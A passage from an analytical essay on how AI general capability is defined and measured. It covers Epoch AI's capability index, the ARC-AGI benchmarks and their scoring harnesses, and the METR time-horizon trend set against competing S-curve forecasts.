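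Ngo considered the paradox important and underrated, but he argued that it also suggests maths and physics might be easy for machines, just as chess and Go turned out to be, despite being hard for people. One response was that chess and Go have finite boards and fixed rules, while maths and physics are open-ended. Language models have since succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which supports Ngo's argument, at least for competition maths.

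That result doesn't settle the disagreement between Erdil and Narayanan. Erdil would expect early success in competition maths because it is abstract, and Narayanan's account also allows for it because the answers can be checked. Law and scientific research are a better test, and in January 2026 Narayanan still considered AI reasoning in those fields "very much unsolved". Both would agree that how hard a task is for people is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for machines, and that is enough to support the case against a single path.

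### One method, many tasks

A chess program takes in a position and returns a move, so it can't be asked about anything else. Some of the training methods behind game-playing programs did carry over to other games. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, another reply to Mitchell, notes how quickly DeepMind got from AlphaGo to MuZero, which could learn Go, chess, shogi and various video games. But each game needed its own training run, and a network trained on Go couldn't apply what it had learned to chess.

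Language models are different because people write about nearly everything they do, so predicting text draws on many kinds of knowledge. Knowing some French helps a model continue "the French word for cheese is", being able to add helps it continue "17 + 25 =", and working out what a half-written computer program is for helps it continue the program. Training doesn't separate these tasks, and the model uses the same set of weights for all of them.

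The user can then set a new task by describing it or giving a few examples. Suppose a shop manager types three customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, and then a fourth complaint. The most likely next word is the name of the right department. Nobody trained the model to sort this shop's complaints, and its weights don't change while it sorts them.

Researchers call this few-shot learning, and GPT-3 could do it for a wide variety of tasks, though often unreliably. This ability was Ngo's main reason for disagreeing with Mitchell, who denied that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. He agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as video games, and tasks with very little. But few-shot learning was progress on tasks with very little data.

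Brooks's complaint about needing a custom learning structure for every problem therefore doesn't apply to language models, although developers do give them extra training in areas such as programming. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he still holds that language models "cannot reason at all" and that people wildly overestimate their competence. They may well not reason the way people do, but a forecaster who took the first claim at face value would not have expected them to solve Olympiad problems. His warning about competence holds up better, because models that solve such problems have also miscounted the objects in a picture, which nobody would expect of a person with the same ability.

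Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that machines will keep their present weaknesses. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that automation would depend on programmers planning explicitly for every contingency. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that later developments overturned that assumption, above all the switch to training on huge amounts of unlabelled data.

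### One number for each model

An AI model that does well in one subject usually does well in others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

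This agreement makes it possible to give each model a single capability score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with the following formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly over a short range of capability, and shallower when the questions range from very easy to very hard.

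For example, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They give a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences that take some common sense to complete. The table gives the scores the formula predicts on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test.

| Model | WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | Invented test (difficulty 2, slope 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (capability 1.60) | 83% | 23% |
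| GPT-5 (capability 2.65) | 93% | 88% |

The same gain in capability adds about 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and more than 60 on the harder test. Someone who followed only one of them would think progress had either nearly stopped or sharply accelerated, depending on the test.

Ho and colleagues' software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the benchmark scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method can cope with the gaps because different models have scores on some of the same benchmarks. If an old model and a newer one have scores on the same easy benchmark, and the newer one and the latest one have scores on the same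 hard benchmark, the software can use the newer model's scores to compare the other two.

The zero point and units of this scale are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach with different units, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. That doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as a day at 23°C isn't 15% hotter than a day at 20°C.

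A single capability score per model accounts for much of the variation in benchmark scores, averaging 81% for benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores. Ho and colleagues' capability score also tracks the length of task that models can complete, as measured by METR, better than most single benchmarks do. It accounts for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks they could check.

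The scale's zero point is WinoGrande, which researchers built to test common sense. This is a little awkward for Dreyfus, who saw common sense as the great obstacle, because recent models are now far above zero. Mitchell could reply that the test covers only a small part of common sense.

### What the benchmarks have in common

A factor common to many benchmarks might reflect only what those benchmarks share. AlphaGo's Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, rose very fast in the mid-2010s, but it measured only skill at Go. If someone tested 179 Go programs on 38 kinds of Go problem, the scores would rise together and a single number would probably summarize each program's scores well, but that number would not measure general intelligence.

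AI benchmarks cover much more than Go, but they leave a lot out. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks often lack realism, probably lean towards maths and reasoning, and fall far short of covering the full range of economically useful tasks.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The figure is typically 40–60% on human intelligence tests, but this difference does not show that models have more general intelligence than people. The paper describes its result as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

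Scores also rise together because models improve over time. Epoch AI warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks covering a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, a ten-year-old will beat a five-year-old at both reading and the high jump, but practising the high jump doesn't improve reading. Newer models are generally trained with more computing power, more data and better methods, which can raise every score at once even if progress on one task doesn't help with another.

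There are signs that developers can improve some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second, much smaller pattern in the scores, though it is only borderline significant. Models that show this pattern strongly are good at tasks that require acting over many steps but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. Anthropic's Claude models often fit this description. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models beat the formula's predictions on a programming benchmark and fell short on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

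The number of factors also depends on which tests and models researchers include. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three separate factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one. No single difficulty score can be right for both people and models, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, much as Moravec would have expected.

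### Which version of the fallacy survives

If Mitchell's first fallacy means that training on a narrow task can't lead to broad ability, language models are a counterexample. Predicting the next piece of text sounds like a very narrow task, but it became the basis for systems that translate, write programs and answer questions about photographs.

It is still a fallacy to treat every impressive result as progress towards general intelligence. A record at Go gives us no reason to expect success at anything else, and a high score on a benchmark that developers trained for may not either. A result is stronger evidence of such progress when the same trained system has also improved at tasks its developers weren't targeting. The correlations between benchmarks are consistent with that kind of improvement, but they can't establish it, because developers may have been targeting all the benchmarked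 tasks.

Dreyfus's doubt about the last step also still applies. Text prediction has taken AI much further than chess programs did, but that doesn't guarantee that it, or the training developers add to it, can produce general intelligence. A new hotel receptionist learns the booking software in her first week and remembers it in her second, whereas most language models still don't update their weights while in use. A higher score on existing benchmarks wouldn't show whether present methods can fix that.

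## Tests of general ability and their results

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but this may only show that developers have trained for all of them. Some researchers have tried to measure general ability more directly, but they define it in very different ways.

### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with food at the end. To score an agent, Legg and Hutter add up its rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate, and give simple environments more weight:

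Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 1/8 when K(μ) is 3 and 1/1,024 when K(μ) is 10.

An agent that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else gets almost no credit. If the shortest program for chess takes 1,000 bits, chess adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number that starts with about 300 zeros after the decimal point. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence. But simulating a hotel's front desk would take a far longer program, so being able to run the desk adds even less. The measure gives nearly all its weight to environments much simpler than the ones people deal with.

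Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, it doesn't follow that simple environments matter more.

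The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) estimates the score by running agents in a random sample of environments.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Psychologists already have tests of general ability for people. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, adapted them for language models, and defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results, and gave each the same weight:

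AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, where each s is between 0% and 10%

There is no fixed set of questions. A person marks the model by hand, using the best tests available for each ability.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Maths | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
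| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, released about two and a half years earlier, and ten of those points came from vision and hearing. A straight line through the two totals would reach 100% around the start of 2029. But neither model scored anything for storing new memories, so ten of the missing points depend on an ability in which there had been no measurable progress. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, since a model with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia.

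*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers the fixed list of abilities a strength, because nobody can quietly drop one after seeing a model fail at it. But "general" here means covering all ten areas, which isn't the same as coping with unfamiliar conditions. Developers can also train a model on material closely resembling the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions to guard against this.

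### Discounting practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill isn't intelligence at all. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task and still be unable to learn anything else. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If we leave out some of the weights, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

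Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is what it has seen since, and generalization difficulty is how much the task differs from that experience. Suppose two programs start with no useful knowledge of a card game and face the same generalization difficulty. If one reaches a given level after 100 hands and the other reaches it after 10 million, the first is 100,000 times as intelligent by this measure. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out that generality then becomes a matter of degree, because a more efficient learner can pick up a wider range of skills.

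One drawback is that once a system stops learning, it has no efficiency to measure. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which proposes a similar ratio, says that such a system has "zero current acquisition efficiency, not zero intelligence", and separately measures what the system already knows.

### Puzzles on a grid

Nobody can measure how much relevant knowledge a person brings to a card game, so Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, on which knowledge and practice should hardly help. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be that all the objects fall to the bottom. The puzzles require some counting, simple geometry and a grasp of what an object is, but no language or facts about the world.

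ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. One example shows a rectangular frame with holes, and coloured shapes that are the wrong size for them. Solving it requires cutting away everything outside the frame, resizing each shape and putting it in the matching hole.

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested the puzzles on 407 people, who received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, which is what they mean when they call the test 100% solvable by humans. Individual people solved about two-thirds of the test grids they attempted.

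The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The winner didn't feel that the program "brings us closer to AGI", according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). In early 2024 the best score was still about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. Scores jumped once systems could adapt to each puzzle or reason at length before answering. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88%, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

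In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a score that Chollet and colleagues treated as little more than noise. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in its review of 2025 that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 later reached 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation suspects that practice accounts for part of this rise. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could have a model write and solve millions of new puzzles of the same type, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. It also reports that a version of Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. By Chollet's formula, a high score after that much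 practice indicates far less intelligence than the same score from a model that has never seen such a puzzle. Still, the official puzzles are private and each has its own rule, so a model can't simply have memorized the answers.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

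ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes a game, code-named ls20, in which the player moves around a map and has to bring a symbol to a matching object. The symbol doesn't match at first, so the player has to discover how to transform it along the way. A newcomer spends some moves finding out how the game works and the rest carrying out a plan.

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level. When ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch that "Humans score 100%", this meant that at least two people had finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games succeeded, or 42%. All ten players finished one of these games, but only two of 14 finished another.

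The score for each level depends on how many moves the AI needs compared with a typical person who completed it:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

Scores are capped slightly above 100%. If the person took 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 50 scores 4%. To save money, ARC Prize ends the attempt after 50 moves. Only moves count, so the AI can think for any length of time between them.

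Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An AI that finishes the first three levels in twice as many moves as the person and then gets stuck scores 25% × 6/15 = 10%. The final result is the average over all games.

These rules are strict enough that most people would score well below 100% too. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. AI models scored far lower when the benchmark launched, but they caught up within months.

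| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

After the 7.8% result, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if one extended the line "the way the AI guys like to do". He was partly making fun of such forecasts, but this one has held up so far. By one measure it was too cautious, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also has a score of 99.9%.

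### Why Astra has two scores

Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and cover the same private games. Each was measured with a different harness, the software that shows the model each frame and sends its moves to the game.

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, dropped the oldest part. ARC Prize's other option, the Provider Adapter harness, preserves the private reasoning and summarizes older material instead of deleting it. OpenAI calls this summarizing "compaction".

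These settings had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison it had published itself. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. But 99.9% seems to me the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn these games, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

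Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that all customers can use, but not a harness built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Early tests show why he rejects such harnesses. A harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

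On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in its own compact shorthand, recording things like the positions of objects and the order of planned moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

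ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra meets this definition. All the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A hotel receptionist who has to calm a guest whose room has flooded can't rely on any of these conditions.

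Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of game. The Decoder notes that ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on games with common kinds of rules but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used and doesn't show whether OpenAI did anything similar for Astra.

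### What might still be missing

Critics who doubt that AGI is close often point to models' difficulty learning after deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for this ability. They argue that developers hide the problem by giving models very long inputs or letting them search through documents. They say these workarounds are expensive and won't work for tasks that take weeks.

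Astra's results weaken this criticism somewhat. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, but it works out how a game functions and uses this on later levels, which is learning in the ordinary sense. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to get through a maze, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether a model remembers what it learned days earlier, or whether it gets better at its job over a year.

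Sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is harder to judge. If we count only moves within a game, Astra learns from less experience than the median person. But Chollet's formula also counts everything the system learned beforehand. A child hears about 100 million words by her early teens, while developers train large models on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. People also inherit a head start from evolution, but Erdil argues that the genome is far too small to encode their skills directly.

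Developers pay for this training only once, and millions of people can then use the model, so the inefficiency may not matter much where data are plentiful, but it matters more where they are scarce. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate work only in areas they already know well and where something can check their answers exactly. People can reason about areas they know little about. Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts against a strict version of this claim, although a game provides exact feedback when the player completes a level.

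Neither test measures physical dexterity. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based so that reflexes don't matter, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch because they want to measure the mind. By their definition, a system without a body could score 100%. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, which taken literally includes riding a bicycle. So a system could meet one definition but not the other, even if everyone agreed on what it could do.

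### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

When an AI system passes a test, sceptics often propose a harder one, and enthusiasts accuse them of moving the goalposts. ARC looks like an obvious example. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3 scored 88% on the original test, ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later, and ARC Prize is already considering what the next version should measure. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target".

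But the accusation is fair only if someone presents a test as sufficient for AGI, then changes their mind once a machine passes it. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed much the same since 2019, and his team began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, when machines were still doing badly on the original. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions would focus on shrinking the remaining gap towards zero. Before Astra's result, ARC Prize had also said that a full score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI.

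Some of the changes have even helped AI systems. ARC Prize originally compared an AI's moves with those of the second-best human player, then switched to the median player. It now also publishes scores on the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC Prize has sometimes made stronger claims for its tests. It says on its website that we can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In its report on the human tests, it says that we don't have AGI yet and calls the data "the receipt". Astra has since matched the median human's efficiency by the benchmark's measure. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even on games the machines could solve.

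Failure on a test can consistently be treated as evidence against AGI without treating success as proof of it. A chef must be able to boil an egg, but most people who can boil an egg aren't chefs. Relying on such tests is a problem because they never commit a sceptic to accepting that AGI has arrived. Putting "AGI" in a test's name makes this problem worse, much like the programmers' habit of calling a loop "UNDERSTAND".

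Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold for general intelligence in advance, as a score of 100% on their ten abilities. In October 2025, they thought it unlikely that any system would reach this within a year.

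## Fitting a curve to past progress

Alberto's half-joking forecast that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year came from extending a line through test scores. Such a line soon has to flatten, because scores can't go above 100%. METR instead tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which has no upper limit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

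Researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. The researchers estimated the length of the remaining tasks.

AI models then try each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For each model, METR fits this curve to the results:

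chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's capability score. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. When β is 1, the odds of success are h to t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on an eight-hour task. Software finds the values of h and β that best fit the model's real results.

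The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" are the time a person would need for the task. They don't mean that the AI can work alone for two hours, a misreading that one of the method's main authors corrected in a note for METR (2026).

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by b per day, the doubling time is log 2 / b. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The fitted line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. It accounts for at least 96% of the variation, whereas linear growth in the horizon itself fits the same data badly.

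Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend line more than any single model's horizon. If their tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will be about the same. If the line is extended, it reaches 167 hours, or a month of working time, around the middle of 2029.

The slope still depends on which tasks and years the fit includes. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again.

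| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row are close partly because METR reused its old results for the models from before 2023. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed.

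### A forecast for February 2026

Suppose a forecaster knows two of the new measurements: 121 minutes for o3, released on 16 April 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released on 7 August. She wants to predict the best horizon on 5 February 2026, the day Anthropic will release Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon has grown by 93 minutes in 113 days, and she has to forecast 182 days ahead.

| Assumption | Calculation in minutes | Forecast |
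| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal steps, from the two models | 214 + 93 × 182/113 | 6.1 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days | 214 × 2^(182/207) | 6.6 hours |
| Constant factor, from the two models | 214 × (214/121)^(182/113) | 8.9 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 214 × 2^(182/89) | 14.7 hours |

METR measured a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, which would have required a doubling time of about 104 days. The comparison is approximate because the figures for o3 and GPT-5 are from before March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

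A linear forecast with equal steps and an exponential one that doubles every 207 days give nearly the same answer, because the shape of the curve hardly matters over less than one doubling. The forecaster's estimate of how fast horizons are growing now matters more, and the two exponential forecasts with fixed doubling times differ by eight hours. The shape becomes important later, and two years after GPT-5 the linear forecast would give a horizon of 14 hours, while doubling every 207 days would give 41.

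The starting point matters too. GPT-5 was already well above METR's long-run line. If that line reaches 167 hours in mid-2029, it passes through only about 2.6 hours in February 2026, so a forecaster who read her answer off it would have done worse than one who assumed equal steps from GPT-5. The 89-day doubling time also benefits from hindsight, since METR calculated it in January 2026 from data that included Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November with a horizon of 320 minutes. A forecast that uses the same doubling time but starts from Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5 gives 9.4 hours, which is too low rather than too high.

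### How firm is the twelve-hour figure?

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives several reasons to be cautious about Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Without the tasks that are publicly available online, the estimate falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, and the forecast of 6.6 hours becomes the best in the table. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

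Oddly, failures on easy tasks can raise a model's estimated horizon. If METR counts every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Each model's curve has a single steepness, so a few failures on easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve predicts more successes on very long tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves reduces recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

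There are also few long tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models of 2025 fell in. The new collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only five of their lengths come from timing people, and the rest are estimates. METR puts the horizon of Opus 4.5 between 170 and 729 minutes. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated.

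These problems make it hard to rank two models with similar horizons or to tell whether the doubling time is 90 days or 130. They don't cast doubt on the finding that horizons have grown from seconds to hours, though how well that growth carries over to real work is a separate question.

### The case for an S-curve

The University of Pennsylvania preprint that predicted a flattening is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to them:

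h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two parameters set how fast the curve rises and when. An S-curve rises faster each month until its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and more slowly each month after that. In the best fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth on this curve had already begun to slow.

Kwa and colleagues had decided against fitting such a curve. They saw no sign of levelling off, so they thought they couldn't use the data to estimate when a plateau might come.

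Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect one. They divide a model's ability into two parts. Base ability comes mostly from training larger networks on more text, and reasoning ability comes from further training to work through problems in steps, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. They multiply the two:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fit treats base ability and reasoning ability as separate S-curves. Base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its own in June 2026. On this account, the overall trend looked like a single exponential because reasoning arrived just as the older source of progress was running out. Progress would then level off unless there were another breakthrough of similar size.

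They support this with a theorem about multiplying several S-curves whose inflections come one after another. Before the first inflection, every curve grows exponentially, and so does their product. Each time a curve levels off, the product grows more slowly. With three curves, the growth rate falls from about 3 to 2, then 1, then 0. Someone who sees only part of this decline could easily mistake it for a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

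In the theorem's simplified version, however, the growth rate can only fall, whereas growth in METR's data seems to have sped up around 2024. Growth can speed up in the fitted version, because the "1 +" allows reasoning to contribute nothing at first and a great deal later. So the theorem shows that a series of S-curves can look like an exponential, but it isn't evidence that AI progress has this structure.

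Kurzweil's long exponential was also a series of S-curves. He expected a new technology to take over whenever an old one stopped improving. Ge and colleagues think this may happen but isn't guaranteed. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their own curve as an alternative, not a firm forecast.

### Minutes or logarithms

The inflection date depends heavily on how one measures the curve's errors. METR fits a line by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve by minimising squared errors in minutes.

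Suppose a curve puts GPT-2 at one minute instead of two seconds, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in the preprint, at 163 minutes instead of 173. Measured in minutes, the errors are about 1 and 10, so after squaring, the error on Codex-Max counts about 100 times as much as the error on GPT-2. But the curve is off by a factor of 30, or nearly five doublings, for GPT-2 and by only 6% for Codex-Max. If the errors are measured in logarithms and squared, the error on GPT-2 counts more than 3,000 times as much as the error on Codex-Max.

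A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. On METR's old tasks, o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had horizons of 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes. Growth over those seven months was almost linear, and an S-curve is closest to linear near its middle, so the fit puts the inflection in mid-2025. A fit in logarithms gives the earlier models much more influence, and their horizons grew by a roughly constant factor.

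There are arguments for fitting the curve to horizons in minutes and for fitting it to their logarithms. A fit in minutes gives little weight to models from 2019, which may be a poor guide to what today's training methods will achieve. But METR's measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, which favours logarithms. Its interval for an early GPT-4 runs from about half the estimate to about double, and so does its interval for Opus 4.5. In minutes, that means an uncertainty of a few minutes for GPT-4 and several hundred for Opus 4.5, so a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the least certain estimates.

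Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the errors are measured in minutes and METR fitted its curve to minimise errors in logarithms. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and nobody had tested either curve on new models.

They don't state how high their plateau is, but it can be roughly estimated because an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The results for o3 in April and Grok 4 in July suggest that the curve was slightly above 100 minutes in June 2025, so the ceiling should be around 3.5 hours.

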